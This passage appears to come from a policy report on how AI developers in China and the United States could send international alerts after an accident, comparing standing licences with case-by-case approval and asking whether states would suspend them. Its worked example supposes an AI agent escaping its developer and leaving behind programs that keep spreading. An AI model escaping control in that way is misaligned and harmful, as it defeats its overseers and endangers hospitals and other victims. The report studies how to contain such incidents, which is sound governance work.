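| Standing licence | Notice, indicators and a bare timeline of the accident | The agency that issued it, on the same day |
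| Desk with a deadline | Notice and indicators by default; the cause if nobody objects | The official on duty, for one message at a time |
| Inspection inside the country | The full log and detailed test results | The host government, for instance by refusing visas |
| Release without the source | Indicators only | The home government before the firm sends them; nobody afterwards |

None of these options would allow the export of the model's weights. A workable arrangement would probably combine several of them. The licence would cover reports made on the first morning, the desk would handle the account of the cause that afternoon, and inspectors would read the log later.

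### The example alert under two timelines

The next table compares case-by-case approval with such a combination, built around a standing licence. In both cases, the firm discovers the escape at 09:40 on Tuesday. Times marked "Legal limit" follow from existing or draft rules, and all other times are assumptions.

| Material | Beijing, case by case | Beijing, standing licence | San Francisco, case by case | San Francisco, standing licence |
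|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 10:00 Wednesday (assumed) | 09:50 Tuesday (assumed) | 11:00 Tuesday (assumed) | 09:50 Tuesday (assumed) |
| Protective indicators | 10:00 Thursday (assumed) | 10:15 Tuesday (assumed) | 12:00 Tuesday (assumed) | 10:15 Tuesday (assumed) |
| Account of the cause, with user data removed | In the twelfth week, if it contains important data (legal limit: 57 working days) | 16:00 Tuesday, after four hours at the desk (assumed) | Wednesday (assumed) | 16:00 Tuesday (assumed) |
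| Full log and detailed tests | After nine weeks, if they need a technology licence (legal limit: 45 working days, under the draft catalogue) | Inspectors read them in China in the third week (assumed) | Up to 90 days, if they need a licence (legal limit) | Up to 90 days, unless the licence also covers them (legal limit) |

No Chinese law clearly requires the Beijing developer to wait until Wednesday to send the notice. The table assumes that a cautious firm asks for permission when it reports to the local cyberspace office, which it may have to do by 13:40 on Tuesday, and that several offices then consult overnight. The indicators take a day longer because more ministries have an interest in them. A bolder firm could send the notice and the indicators on Tuesday morning under either system. Both developers can also tell the maker of the server program about the flaw immediately, with or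 without a standing licence.

In the slow version, the German emergency team first hears from the Beijing developer almost 32 hours after the agent escaped. Meanwhile, the programs the agent left behind keep spreading, and by Thursday some of the server addresses are out of date. With a standing licence, the team would receive the notice ten minutes after the firm discovered the escape, and the indicators 25 minutes later.

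The San Francisco developer would send its notice only 70 minutes sooner, because American law barely restricts it now. China would therefore give up a day or more of control over its firms' messages in return for alerts that American firms could mostly send already. To make the exchange more even, Washington could let Chinese companies on its Entity List receive the account of the cause, since sending it to them may now require a licence.

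The assumed times also depend on governments issuing the licence before any accident. Even a procedure as quick as the October registrations of DeepSeek and MiniMax, which took up to six days, would be too slow for the indicators.

### Whether a state would suspend the licence when it matters most

A government could suspend a standing licence after issuing it, and would be most tempted to do so when an accident was grave and relations were bad. The American order of June 2026 against two Anthropic models is strong evidence of this risk. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. It concludes that a state that produces frontier models can withdraw access within days, even from its allies. If the United States treats its allies this way, China has little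 reason to expect a licence for alerts to last through a confrontation.

Customers need continued access to a model, but an alert has served much of its purpose once the recipient has read it. The licence therefore only has to last through the first half-hour after discovery. An official who learned of the accident at 10:30 could block the log and the follow-up calls, but could not recall a notice sent at 09:50.

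A government that expected trouble could suspend the licence beforehand, perhaps at the start of a crisis over Taiwan. The agreement could make this harder by requiring public notice, delaying any suspension for 72 hours and exempting accidents that had already begun. A determined state could break these terms, or phone its developers and tell them to keep quiet. But if it suspended the licence publicly, the duty officer in Germany would at least know that silence from Beijing no longer meant that nothing had happened, and could ask hosting companies and other victims for information instead.

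The audit agreement has lasted through four years of trade disputes, but both sides know that Chinese companies could lose their American listings if it ended. The only penalty for ending an agreement on alerts would be losing the other side's warnings. That penalty is weak if the receiving body shares indicators widely, since a state that stopped its own firms from sending alerts could still read everyone else's. The body could reserve more detailed accounts for participants in good standing, but it should not withhold the indicators, because hospitals would suffer for their government's decision.

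The objection is therefore most serious for the notice. In a confrontation, the German and American governments would most want to hear from the developer that the attack was an accident. But the Chinese government would then have the strongest reason to control that statement, so foreigners would have the least reason to believe it. No licence can solve that problem, though the body could still circulate the indicators that day without mentioning China.
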